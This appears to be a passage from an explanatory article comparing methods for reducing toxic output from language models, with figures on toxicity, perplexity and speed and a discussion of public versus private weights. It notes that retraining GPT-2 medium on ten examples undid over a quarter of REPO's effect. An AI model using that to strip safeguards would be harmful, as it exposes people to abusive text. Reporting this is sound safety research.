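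TIDE reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 63.9% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.5. The 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE runs until the text no longer scores as toxic on Perspective, which is also used to evaluate the result. But TIDE also did better than the alternatives at similar perplexity when scored with Detoxify. It can take up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD, which steers word choice with a separate reward model. The tests used only base models, so how well TIDE works on aligned ones remains to be tested.

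### Private and public weights

The value of each approach depends on who has the model's parameters, or weights. If a company keeps them on its own servers, users can't switch off SASA or TIDE, and they can't retrain a model treated with REPO or IF-Guide. Both kinds of method then protect against toxic replies in ordinary use, and they can be combined. In Pythia-1B, adding RAD to IF-Guide lowered toxicity probability from 6.5% to 2.0%. Relearning is less of a concern when the company keeps the weights, unless it lets customers fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

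Once a model's weights are public, run-time methods such as the steering by Li and colleagues protect only people who choose to use them. Changes to the weights stay in the model, so someone who downloads a version treated with REPO gets the less toxic model by default. That helps the many users who don't want to produce abuse. The protection against those who do depends on how well the model resists retraining, and in GPT-2 medium, retraining on ten examples was enough to undo more than a quarter of REPO's effect.
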